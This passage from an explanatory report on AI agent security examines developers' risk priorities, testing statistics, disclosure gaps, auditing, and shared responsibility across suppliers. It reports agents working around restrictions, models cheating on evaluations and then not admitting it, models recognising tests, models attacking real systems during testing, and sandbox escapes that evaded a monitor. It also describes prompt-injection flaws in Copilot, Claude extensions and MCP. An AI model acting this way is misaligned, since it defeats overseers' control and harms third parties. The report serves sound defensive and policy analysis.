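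In the ranking exercise, developers tended to rank a risk higher when nobody fully understood how to fix it than when the fix looked straightforward. A team that works down its list from the top could therefore leave the easiest protections until last. But a low rank doesn't prove neglect, since a team may make an easy fix without debating it.

### Where privacy ranks

IBM's developers gave most weight to risks that threatened the product. Fourteen mentioned the quality of the agent's work, 13 mentioned users' willingness to adopt it, and 12 mentioned failures after release. Lee and colleagues conclude that the developers prioritized product and business risks over wider harms, including harms to end users' privacy.

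Fourteen developers did raise leaks of personal or proprietary information, which qualifies that conclusion. The article's list of participants appears to give each person's five risks in ranked order. Of the first 20 people on it, eight included such a leak, and seven of those eight put it first.

These leaks include trade secrets as well as personal data, which may explain the difference. One developer ranked the exposure of personal data highly because clients always worry about it. Developers seem to give privacy higher priority when a paying client might object, which would do little to protect people who aren't clients, such as the wholesaler's customers.

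Surveys of AI practitioners, by contrast, have found that they put privacy first. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, and privacy ranked highest in all four that compared how practitioners rank concepts such as fairness, transparency and privacy. The review links this to existing privacy law. Practitioners may well rank privacy first as a principle but lower among the concrete risks to a product they have to ship. The review also found that practitioners who recognise a value do not always prioritise it in daily work.

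All the developers in the IBM study worked for one company, which had an AI ethics board and its own governance tools, and all had experience of reducing risks. Developers elsewhere may know less and do less. The researchers relied on what developers told them and did not inspect the products. The counts show how many developers brought up a theme, so although only 12 mentioned lost performance, the other 23 may have lost some too. The bow-tie exercise covered only risks that a team had tried to mitigate, so it is better evidence of the drawbacks of controls than of why some teams never start.

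### Restrictions that teams adopt for other reasons

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of organisations in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or in pilots. They also surveyed 306 practitioners, focusing on 86 responses about systems at the same stages.

The interviewed teams put the quality and correctness of an agent's output before security. Only 29 people in the survey ranked their challenges. Of these, 38% put technical performance first, compared with 17% for compliance and user trust and 3% for governance. The question grouped security with system integration and testing, so it is unclear how security alone would have ranked. The systems did carry risk, since 69% of them retrieved confidential or sensitive data.

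Yet many of these teams restricted their agents heavily. Six of the 20 let the agent read but not change anything. One such agent diagnosed faults in a live service and proposed a repair, which an engineer then carried out. Three teams used a sandbox or simulation, where mistakes cannot reach the live system. One team put a layer of simplified functions between the agent and the company's real tools. Another gave the agent the same permissions as its user, but the agent could get around these limits when tools or documents had conflicting permissions. Across the survey, 68% of systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

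Teams adopted most of these limits to make their agents reliable, but the limits also provided some security. A read-only agent can't damage a live system, even if it makes a mistake or an attacker hijacks it. In exchange, the teams gave up autonomy that they did not yet trust their agents with. Two-thirds of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, so many of them had time for a slow security check.

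Restrictions meant to limit an agent's ordinary mistakes also protect against attacks, but only partly. A read-only agent can still disclose what it reads, for example by requesting a web address that contains customer data. The protection may also be temporary, because teams will have less reason to keep the restrictions as models make fewer ordinary mistakes, even if the models remain easy to hijack.

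Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. They present their results as evidence of how practitioners approach deployment, and caution against reading the percentages as fixed estimates for the whole industry.

### Builders of coding agents

In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) found a more deliberate neglect of safety among people who build agents for software engineering. They interviewed 20 practitioners at 12 organisations between February and May 2026, then surveyed 80 practitioners to check the findings. Interviewees described teams that recognised a danger but hesitated to add safeguards that might reduce performance, and one said that "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed".

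Two interviewees each described a serious failure, so each account has only one source. In the first, an agent in a production system spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a flaw that let it bypass a restriction on broadcasting messages. In the second, an agent launched several thousand sub-agents, which ran out of working memory, lost their instructions and deleted the user's home directory.

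Among survey respondents, 80.8% rated enforcing high-risk limits outside the model's written instructions as effective. This practice includes intercepting tool calls, sandboxing, requiring explicit human authorisation and least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its present task needs. These ratings are opinions rather than test results, and they do not show how many respondents use such limits. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked for large technology companies, while 55 of the 80 survey respondents came from Prolific, a service that recruits research participants online. Even so, a lack of awareness seems unlikely to explain why the safeguards are missing.

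The prospect of better models gives engineers another reason to put off work on controls. Several interviewees said that rules and workflows built around a weak model can hold back a stronger one, and a team must then spend effort removing them. A vendor that expects a better model within months may prefer to wait. Waiting makes sense for a rule that compensates for a model's poor planning, but much less for a list of approved recipients, which limits the damage from a hijacking no matter how capable the model is.

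### Does the trade-off explain inaction?

One could conclude from these studies that firms that want useful agents will leave them exposed, because agents are useful when they have access and freedom, and controls reduce both. Anthropic (2026) supports part of this argument in its reply to NIST's request for information. It argues that if a person has to approve every action, much of the gain in efficiency disappears and the person might as well do the task.

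Interruptions are a good reason not to require approval for everything, but they do not explain why a vendor would leave out a recipient list, which interrupts nobody during ordinary correspondence. Someone has to build the list, connect it to the supplier database and keep it up to date, and IBM's developers mentioned engineering costs almost twice as often as lost performance. When a team omits such a control because of its budget or schedule, calling the omission a conflict between safety and usefulness makes it sound more inevitable than it is.

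Amazon's reply to NIST goes further and argues that tight constraints help make agents useful. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, a summary of the reply by Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, proposes a "security box" around each agent, made up of deterministic controls that fix which tools the agent can use, what it can do with them and which data it can reach. AWS calls the box a precondition for getting value from an agent responsibly. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review of the replies to NIST, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) also read Amazon's proposal as an argument that constraints enable use.

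Under AWS's approach, a company extends an agent's freedom one type of operation at a time:

1. A person makes the final decision on actions with serious consequences, such as payments or messages that contain sensitive information.
2. The company records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened afterwards.
3. If the record is good over a sustained period, the company reviews that type of action afterwards instead of approving it beforehand.
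4. Eventually, the agent may carry out that type of action alone. The company brings approval back if the record worsens, and it keeps some limits permanently because it could never accept the consequences of a failure.

The wholesaler might begin by approving every order the agent proposes. If software permanently prevents the agent from exporting customer records, the directors know that it cannot do so even if it is hijacked. Because of this restriction, they may be willing to delegate more purchasing by letting the agent place small orders with familiar suppliers unsupervised.

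There is some evidence for this effect. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, only one let its agent explore without a fixed plan, and it did so in a sandbox with rigorous automated checks on the results. Anthropic reports that large companies and regulated industries want security guarantees before they use agents for sensitive work. NIST's respondents also widely agreed that security concerns hold back adoption.

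But AWS and Anthropic both sell agent products, and AWS also sells the components of the security box. Neither reports how much more work customers delegated after tightening their controls. A study could test the claim by comparing similar teams before and after they introduced such controls, and counting the tasks they delegated and the approvals they still required.

The claim also assumes that the firm is worried about the risk. Tight controls encourage cautious firms to use agents more, but give careless firms little reason to change. A bank that has kept its agent away from customer accounts benefits from the controls because they let it grant some access. A wholesaler that gave its agent all its records on the first day gets no new benefit, and much of the loss that the controls would prevent falls on its customers.

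The trade-off best explains inaction when the task is open-ended and it is unclear in advance which tools or contacts the agent will need. For routine work such as reordering stock, the studies offer more evidence that inaction stems from the cost of building controls, a shortage of reliable ones, and competing business priorities.

### Making restrictions cheaper

Some IBM developers designed their agents so that people could undo whatever the agent did. An employee can then let the agent proceed and correct its mistakes afterwards, which is faster than approving each step. Wallsten and Oh Lam list monitoring with rollback (returning to an earlier state) among the concrete measures that NIST's respondents requested most often. Two of the IBM developers pointed out that some actions can't be reversed. Sending out customer records is one example. Designers could delay such actions. The purchasing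 agent might hold each outgoing message for ten minutes, which would help only if a person or program checked the queue.

Other proposals match the controls to the task. AWS has published a matrix in which basic sign-in and read-only accounts are enough for agents with little autonomy, while more autonomous agents need continuous checks on their identity and on whom they are acting for. AWS also describes software that inspects details of a tool call, such as the recipient of a message. Teams can write a policy in ordinary language, have software turn it into formal rules and review the result. This could reduce the engineering effort that IBM's developers mentioned most often, and the finished rules would stay the same from run to run. The review is essential because rules drafted by a language model can differ from what the team meant.

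Lee and colleagues propose design documents in which a team would record which kinds of autonomy its product relies on, what risks these create and what the product would lose under each possible control. The team would also note whether a control depends on an AI model and could therefore fail in the same way as the agent. It could measure the loss from each control by testing the agent with and without it, as was done for CaMeL. It would also need to measure how much risk each control removed, because otherwise the document would make every control look like a pure loss.

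The same article suggests a shared collection of before-and-after examples from products whose designers reduced a risk. Such a collection could show developers that some trade-offs are false. For example, a developer who knew only about banning email would also find the recipient list. Lee and colleagues did not test either idea. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners already struggle to keep documentation current when models change quickly, and that some fear documentation will become a compliance exercise.

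## Proving that an agent is secure

A vendor that adds a recipient list to the purchasing agent still has to convince the wholesaler that the agent is safe enough to use. The wholesaler needs assurance, which is evidence that justifies confidence in a system's security. Without this evidence, even a vendor that wants a secure product cannot tell whether it has built one.

### Testing, certification and disclosure

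Testing, certification and disclosure can each help show that an agent is secure, but a company can do any of them and still give buyers little reason for confidence.

A test records what an agent did in particular runs. If a vendor sends its agent 300 poisoned price lists and no records leak, the vendor still needs a reason to expect the same result with the lists that criminals will write. A certificate is an outside body's statement that a product or company met certain requirements on a certain date. It supports confidence in an agent's security only if those requirements covered the ways the agent might fail. Public disclosure lets outsiders check the evidence, but the evidence may be thin or may show that the product is insecure.

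*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that HubSpot's Breeze, which companies use to build their own agents, has data security certifications and that a security firm has tried to break into it. HubSpot did not publish the test's method or results. A buyer therefore knows that a test took place, but not whether it included prompt injection or how well the agents did.

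### Why agents are hard to assess

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so a single run without a failure is weak evidence that an agent is secure, and testers have to estimate how often it fails.

Jenkins and colleagues also point out that an agent can pass an audit and then behave differently because of an update, a new tool or a developer's modification. A product with ten optional tools has 1,024 possible combinations of tools, and each new version of the model could behave differently with any of them.

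Agents can also behave differently when they work together. Suppose the purchasing agent takes requests from a second agent that monitors stock. Each may pass its own tests, but if the stock agent reads a malicious instruction on a web page and passes it on, the purchasing agent may accept a request that it would have refused from an unknown source. Leon Staufer, who led the Index, told Free Malaysia Today (*Crucial safety info missing on AI 'agents'*, 2026) that evaluations should match the context in which people use an agent, but that this is very hard and only the very big AI companies do it.

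Jenkins and colleagues believe that engineers cannot test agents as deterministic systems and that better methods will not change this. That is convincing for the model, but an agent also contains ordinary software, and engineers can test a deterministic control such as the recipient list in the usual way. A vendor can therefore make its product easier to assess by moving the most important limits out of the model and into that software.

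### What a clean test proves

If each hostile message independently has the same probability *p* of hijacking an agent, the chance that *n* messages all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for *p* to find the 95% upper bound, the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with a test in which every message failed. For large *n*, this bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

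| Clean independent trials | Upper bound on the success rate | Expected compromises in 10,000 hostile messages at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% | 300 |
| 300 | About 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 1 |

A vendor whose agent resisted all 300 poisoned price lists can rule out attack success rates much above 1%, but 10,000 similar messages could still produce up to about 100 compromises on average. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test is too small to show this. A single successful attack among the 300 would have raised the upper bound to about 1.6%.

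The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but in test sets they often aren't. If the vendor wrote its 300 messages by rewording ten basic tricks 30 times each, and all versions of a trick succeed or fail together, the test amounts to ten trials and the upper bound is about 26%.

An adaptive attacker causes a more serious problem. The formula applies to future messages only if they come from the same distribution as the test messages, but an adaptive attacker studies each failure and rewrites the next message to find what works. More trials with the old messages make the estimate more precise, but no more relevant to this attacker. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat defences with reported attack success rates near zero.

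A more useful test is to hire or build an adaptive attacker and report how far it gets with a stated number of attempts, amount of computing power and level of knowledge about the defence. Even then, the result applies only to attackers no stronger than the one tested.

### Models that recognise tests

A test is also less informative if the model can detect that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported on this problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

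The 96% measures how often the model raised the possibility that it was in a test, not how often it concluded that it was or whether it then acted differently. A model that raised this possibility just as often in real work could not save its good behaviour for tests, so the same measurement from ordinary use would help interpret the 96%.

Anthropic's own measure is more closely tied to behaviour. An investigator used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that signs of test recognition were connected to a concrete choice. The share of transcripts that reached this level was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) cites these numbers in a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and complains that Anthropic says little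 about whether recognition made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

Testing can make an agent look safer than it is if the model behaves better under test, or more dangerous than it is if the model behaves worse because it thinks the people involved are simulated. There is some evidence of the second effect. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, against real people who had no part in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But the model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

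Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model may have recognised the test. For example, the purchasing agent might refuse a planted email because the supplier is obviously invented, but a criminal writing from a real supplier's mailbox would give no such clue.

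Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes how the company tries to make its tests more realistic by basing scenarios on real internal transcripts and running them on realistic infrastructure. This should make the tests harder to recognise, though Anthropic concedes that its measures of recognition are imperfect.

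A model can also pass a test in a way the testers did not intend. AISI tested five leading models in 475 cybersecurity runs each, and all five cheated at least once, for example by looking up answers online or working around network restrictions. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time when asked afterwards. A vendor that only checks whether its agent completed a purchase could record a success even if the agent got around a restriction to do it.

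### What companies disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, shows how much of this evidence reaches the public. Staufer and colleagues used AI models to search for candidates and found 95. They kept 30 that met their criteria on 31 December 2025:

- **Agency:** The system had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things outside itself and adapt to new tasks.
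- **Impact:** It had to attract at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 stars on GitHub, or come from a developer worth at least $1 billion or one that belonged to certain industry safety or transparency initiatives.
- **Practicality:** It had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suitable for general purposes.

The sample consisted of 12 chat products, 13 business platforms and five browser agents. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each, eight of them on safety, evaluation and social impact. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on those topics across the 30 products. The share missing was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products.

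Only four of the 30 systems had safety evaluations that covered the agent as well as the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study in the same paper counts two.) The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 systems and no information about outside testing for 23. Companies reported capability benchmark scores for nine of the 30, so some publicised their agents' capabilities but disclosed little about their safety.

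An empty entry does not mean that a company did no testing. The researchers used "None found" when they saw no public information and "None" only for a confirmed absence. They did not test any agent themselves, and they read documentation only in English and Mandarin. A company may also show results to large customers under a confidentiality agreement.

Disclosing safety information does not prove that a product is secure. Claude Code was the only system with information in all eight safety entries, but it was also one of eight systems with known incidents or reported security concerns. Because of the gaps in disclosure, ordinary buyers and people whose data an agent holds often have no safety information to check.

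Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% replied at all, and four sent substantive comments, which the researchers incorporated. The project's website still presents the December 2025 snapshot and accepts corrections (AI Agent Index, *Further Details*). The counts therefore exclude later publications, such as the 2026 system cards that report hijacking rates for browser and coding agents. They also exclude specialised products like the wholesaler's purchasing agent, because the Index covers only general-purpose systems.

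Disclosure about the underlying models is also patchy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators and found that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to about 40. New indicators and newly added companies may explain part of the fall, but most companies scored in both years also declined. Developers published many evaluations, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. This overlap matters for security because a model trained on the attacks in a test may resist those attacks but remain vulnerable to new ones.

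### From certificates to continuous auditing

Jenkins and colleagues conclude that certifying an agent once is not enough, because a certificate describes one configuration at one time. Someone therefore has to keep collecting evidence while the agent runs, and reassess the agent when its behaviour differs too much from what the assessors saw.

For the wholesaler, continuous auditing might involve software that logs every tool call and counts how many customer records the agent opens per order. Staff could review a sample of the logs each week. With a supplier's agreement, they could also send the agent poisoned emails through that supplier's real account, using invented customer records as bait. The model would have fewer clues that these emails were a test because they would arrive among genuine ones.

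The argument shows that a certificate expires, but certification is still useful for parts that stay fixed, such as the recipient list. Continuous auditing also cannot replace an assessment before release. For example, an audit on Friday may reveal that the agent sent out a customer file on Tuesday, when it is too late to retrieve it.

An obvious objection to this testing is its cost. At two minutes per trial, the 30,000 clean trials that would bring the upper bound down to 0.01% take 1,000 hours of agent time, and a new model version makes the result obsolete. Jenkins and colleagues warn that the computing and environmental burden of monitoring and auditing is substantial and often overlooked. All four agent-specific evaluations in the Index came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, perhaps because smaller vendors cannot afford them or have less reason to publish them. A sensible response is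 to match the auditing effort to the damage an agent could do. An agent that can look up one address per order needs far less auditing than one that can export the whole customer file.

Human reviewers cannot read every action of a busy agent, so other AI models would have to do much of the auditing, and someone would have to establish that those models are reliable. Jenkins and colleagues leave open whether the auditors should be people, AI systems that are not agents, or certified agents. An auditing model reads the agent's logs, which may contain an attacker's text, so instructions hidden in that text could target the auditor as well.

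AISI's experience suggests that AI monitors are useful but incomplete protection. In one experiment, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技. The 45% figure excludes refusals, which made up 64% of the model's runs, and AISI tested a version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

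Checking the reasoning as well would help, but this is also becoming less reliable. The same report describes recent models that can solve harder problems without writing out their steps and can omit specified content from their reasoning when told to. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly.

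Measuring how much an AI monitor misses partly solves the problem of auditing the monitor itself. For its study of cheating, AISI tested its monitor on examples that people had already identified, used the result to estimate how many cases the monitor overlooked, and presented its counts as lower bounds. People still have to find the examples, and a monitor that recognises known kinds of cheating may miss a new one, but a measured error rate is more useful to a buyer than an assurance that an AI checks everything.

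### Deciding when to reassess

Vendors may change an agent's instructions or tools every week, so requiring a full reassessment after every change would be unworkable. A lax rule would let an old certificate cover what has become a different product, and vendors have an interest in calling each change minor.

Measurement alone cannot settle the matter, because small changes in a low failure rate are hard to detect. To notice reliably that an update has doubled an agent's hijacking rate from 1% to 2%, a tester needs roughly 2,000 trials before the update and 2,000 after it. A practical scheme would therefore also name events that trigger a reassessment automatically. Jenkins and colleagues mention updates, reconfiguration and connection to new tools as occasions when oversight duties may change. For the purchasing agent, the triggers might work as follows:

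| Change | Earlier evidence it weakens | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor switches to a new model | All results on how often attacks succeed | Repeat the attack tests before release |
| The agent gains access to a payment service | Conclusions about the damage a hijacking could do | Test the new tool, including together with email |
| A stock-monitoring agent starts sending it requests | Tests of the purchasing agent alone | Test the two agents together |
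| An employee adds a supplier to the approved list | None, if the software still enforces the list | Record the change |
| Customer lookups per order double for no known reason | The assumption that the agent behaves as it did in tests | Suspend access to the records and investigate |

A scheme like this also needs someone with the authority to suspend or revoke an approval. Jenkins and colleagues list as research questions who should have this authority, who should watch for changes after release, and what evidence should justify recertification. They describe no trial of such a scheme, so it is unclear how many reassessments the triggers would cause or how many failures they would prevent.

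### Shared benchmarks and common test rules

Companies have made more progress on shared benchmarks, which put different models through the same tests. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker covers 17 criteria, including indirect prompt injection and reward hacking (exploiting gaps in the scoring instead of doing the task). According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the chance that at least one of 15 injection attacks would succeed ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an Nvidia model, a difference large enough to help vendors choose between models.

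Gray Swan funds the public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. It developed 12 of the tests with Nvidia, whose model nonetheless came last on prompt injection. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* quotes a Gray Swan executive who wants evidence that others can verify and challenge. However, the tracker compares models, while the wholesaler needs to know whether a finished agent is secure with its own tools and permissions. Well-known benchmarks are also especially likely to overlap with training data.

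A reliability protocol could make tests of finished agents easier to compare. It would set in advance which version and tools to test, how often to repeat each task, how many attempts an attacker gets and what counts as a failure. The protocol could also require each vendor to publish the number of trials, so buyers could work out the upper bound themselves.

These rules would still depend on information that buyers often lack. The wholesaler, for example, can order new tests after a model change only if the vendor tells it about the change.

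## Who is responsible for an agent built from many suppliers' parts

The wholesaler will hear about a model change only if someone has the job of announcing it. Several companies supply an agent's parts, and when something goes wrong, "who is responsible" can mean at least four things.

### Four meanings of responsibility

**Causal contribution** means that the harm would have been smaller or avoided if a party had acted differently. **Responsibility for a task** means that someone took on a job beforehand, such as keeping the list of approved recipients up to date. **Accountability** is the obligation to explain to somebody else what happened and why. **Liability** is the obligation to pay for the loss.

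A party can have one of these kinds of responsibility without the others. The supplier whose mailbox the criminal took over may have contributed to the leak by using a weak password, but it never had the job of protecting the wholesaler's customers. An insurer may have to pay for a leak it did nothing to cause.

Suppose the companies behind the purchasing agent have fairly ordinary contracts. The four meanings might then apply as follows, although the law may distribute liability differently:

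| Party | Causal contribution | Task it took on | Must explain to | May have to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its model followed the hidden instruction | Make the model more resistant, with no guarantee | The agent vendor | The vendor, if their contract allows a claim |
| Agent vendor | Its software let a model that reads outside mail export records | Supply a working purchasing agent | The wholesaler | The wholesaler |
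| Email provider | Its service delivered the file | Deliver mail from authorised accounts | The wholesaler | Probably nobody |
| Wholesaler | It gave the agent the whole customer file | Protect its customers' data | Its customers and the regulator | Its customers, and the state if there is a fine |

When the wholesaler complains, the vendor can reply that the model followed instructions in a stranger's email and that the wholesaler chose to give the model access to the customer file. The model developer can reply that it published the model's failure rate and that the vendor decided what the model could export. The email provider can point out that the message came from an authorised account. The wholesaler can answer that the vendor's product offered access to all the customer records or none.

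These replies can all be true, because a harm can have many causes. But none of the contracts required anyone to stop outside text from triggering an export. Each company could have reduced the risk, but each had some reason to think another would.

### The case for sharing responsibility, and the objection

No single company controls the model, the infrastructure and the data, so the usual answer is that security is a shared responsibility. This is already how cloud computing works, where the provider secures the buildings and machines and the customer decides who may open its files. *Securing Agentic AI* gives the same answer and suggests adapting the cloud's division of responsibility to agents.

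Sharing responsibility gives companies several chances to catch the same mistake, but it can leave people less safe than giving the duty to one company if each relies on the others. Suppose three companies independently check outgoing messages and each catches 90% of leaks. Together they miss one leak in 1,000. If each company is less careful because the other two are also checking, and catches only half, together they miss one in eight. A single careful company would miss one in ten.

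A general list of duties does little to clarify who is responsible when an agent fails. The table of roles in *Securing Agentic AI* requires in-house developers, end users and suppliers of security products all to look out for anomalies, but it doesn't specify which of them must stop the agent when one appears. The paper acknowledges that responsibility for failures is still unclear between developers, deployers and vendors.

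Lee and colleagues interviewed developers at IBM, who described the same problem inside one company. One developer's agent depended on another team's tool, which had a vulnerability in its code. Fixing it was "not a priority for them", so the developer's team had to look for workarounds. Another developer promised to make the agent's behaviour as reproducible as possible, but considered any remaining failure "basically the organization's responsibility". A third worked on a system that combined agents from several teams, and could not easily tell which team should answer for a failed action.

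The developers also disagreed about users' responsibility. One regarded the agent as a tool and would blame the office worker using it if it worked badly. Another wanted to separate the agent's failures from the user's, arguing that a company should not fire an employee for something the agent did.

At IBM, a senior manager could in principle settle disputes between teams over responsibility. Separate companies have no common manager, but their contracts can assign tasks more precisely than the habits of neighbouring teams. Interviews at one company cannot show which arrangement leaves more work undone.

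A clearer example of a duty that fell between two companies comes from Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests it ran with an outside partner, Irregular. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access. One model published a malicious software package, and Fortune (2026) reports that 15 real systems installed it in the hour or so before it disappeared. The tests were not isolated, even though both companies had good reason to isolate them.

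### Three flaws and the responses to them

When outside researchers find a security flaw in an agent product, someone has to take responsibility for fixing it. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, the companies responded very differently.

The start-up Aim Security found the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, after spending about three months working out how Microsoft 365 Copilot operates. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the attack also made Copilot conceal where the hidden instructions came from. Customers could not fix the flaw because Microsoft runs the service, and they could not take precautions because Aim kept it confidential until there was a fix.

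Microsoft accepted the task of fixing the flaw but took five months. It attempted a fix in April, discovered further problems in May and had solved them by the time Aim published on 11 June. Aim's cofounder, Adir Gruss, considered this very slow and said one reason was the time it took to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the new kind of flaw to them. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers and that customers did not need to do anything.

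The second case concerns Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that let Anthropic's assistant use programs and services from a person's own computer. LayerX, a browser security company, disclosed a flaw in them on 9 February 2026. Its report, *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, describes a test in which a user asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it". One event contained instructions to download and run code, and Claude did so through another extension that can execute commands. Anyone able to put an event in the calendar could therefore take over the computer.

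Anthropic declined to fix this flaw, telling LayerX that it "falls outside our current threat model", meaning the set of attacks the product is supposed to withstand. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* also quotes a spokesperson as saying that the attack works only if a user has intentionally installed the tools and allowed them to run without prompts. The flaw was still unfixed when LayerX published its findings.

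Anthropic's reply accurately describes what users did, but it does not settle who should act. A person who installs a calendar connector and a tool for running commands has agreed to both, but may never have considered that text from the calendar could trigger a command. Claude chooses how to combine the tools, so Anthropic is in a good position to require confirmation before that happens. Users can only remove an extension or turn its prompts back on. LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10, but that score measures potential damage and does not determine who should fix the flaw.

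The third flaw is deeper in the supply chain, in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. Anthropic created it in late 2024, and OpenAI, Google and most major AI coding tools have since adopted it. An application can use MCP to start a connector as a program on the same machine. OX Security, another security company, found that text from a user can reach the command that starts the program without being checked, which lets an attacker run their own commands. Anthropic's standard software kits work this way, so developers who build on them inherit the weakness by default. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic declined to patch the protocol and told the researchers that the behaviour was "expected".

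That position is reasonable in that software for starting programs has to run commands, and a developer whose application lets strangers edit those commands has arguably made a mistake. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* instead blames a design decision at the core of MCP. Leaving the repair to application developers takes more work. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that the researchers went through more than 30 separate disclosures, which led to ten entries rated critical or high in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A safer default in the kits could have protected all new applications at once, whereas separate patches help only the projects that someone has checked. Anthropic had also donated MCP to a foundation in December 2025, which added another organisation that might change the default.

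In the Copilot case, one company ran the whole service and fixed the flaw for everyone. In the other two, users or developers had assembled the parts, and Anthropic left precautions to them. Security companies, which benefit from attention to serious problems, found and publicised all three flaws, so the cases are not evidence of how often vendors decline to act. They do show that a vendor can correctly attribute a problem to the user's configuration and still leave precautions to someone poorly placed to take them.

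### Why responsibility depends on records

An investigator has to reconstruct the purchasing agent's leak to establish who contributed to it. The supplier's email provider has the sign-in records for the hijacked mailbox. The agent vendor has the text the model received and the tool calls it requested, and the model developer may be the only one who knows which version of the model answered. The wholesaler has the access log for its customer database. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a supervisor may need logs that another company controls. If the vendor deleted its records or refuses to share them, the wholesaler can prove that the file was leaked but not why.

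The investigator also cannot rely on a single rerun, because the agent may act differently the next time. A partial solution is to run the task many times with the suspicious email and many times without it. If the agent exports the file in 60 of 100 runs with the email and in none of 100 without it, the email almost certainly contributed. But this comparison is possible only if the vendor kept the full input, the settings and access to the same version of the model.

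In the Future of Life Institute's *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) recommends logging how an agent divided up its goal, which plans it considered, which tools it called and its final output. The logs should be open to users and tamper-evident, so that any later change can be detected. Mallah argues that consumer agents mostly lack such logs because companies haven't built them, not because of any technical barrier. An agent's written plan may not fully explain why it acted, so its tool calls and the text it read are stronger evidence.

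Detailed records can harm the people they describe. A full log of the purchasing agent would contain customers' names and addresses, suppliers' confidential prices and every employee request. A manager could use it to monitor how hard the clerk works, and a criminal who stole it would no longer need to hijack the agent. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox, because recording identities, sessions and content for accountability may amount to surveillance. Their example is an agent that guards the devices in a home. Someone has to monitor the agent, but anyone with access to its records can learn what the household does.

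### The records of a medical agent

The conflict between auditing an agent and protecting privacy is sharpest in medicine. The experts at the Valencia workshop considered a medical agent that could make a catastrophic error. Someone must be able to audit such an agent, but its audit trail may contain intimate information about patients.

Suppose a hospital's agent reads a patient's file and proposes a drug dose, which a doctor approves. The dose is far too high because the agent used an outdated body weight. An investigator needs to know which weight the agent read, where it came from, which version of the model calculated the dose, and what the doctor saw before approving it. The complete record also reveals that the patient was once treated for addiction, which is irrelevant to the dose.

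Jenkins and colleagues name several ways to keep the evidence while exposing less of the patient's life. In the hospital, they might work like this:

| Method | How it would work | What it still exposes |
|---|---|---|
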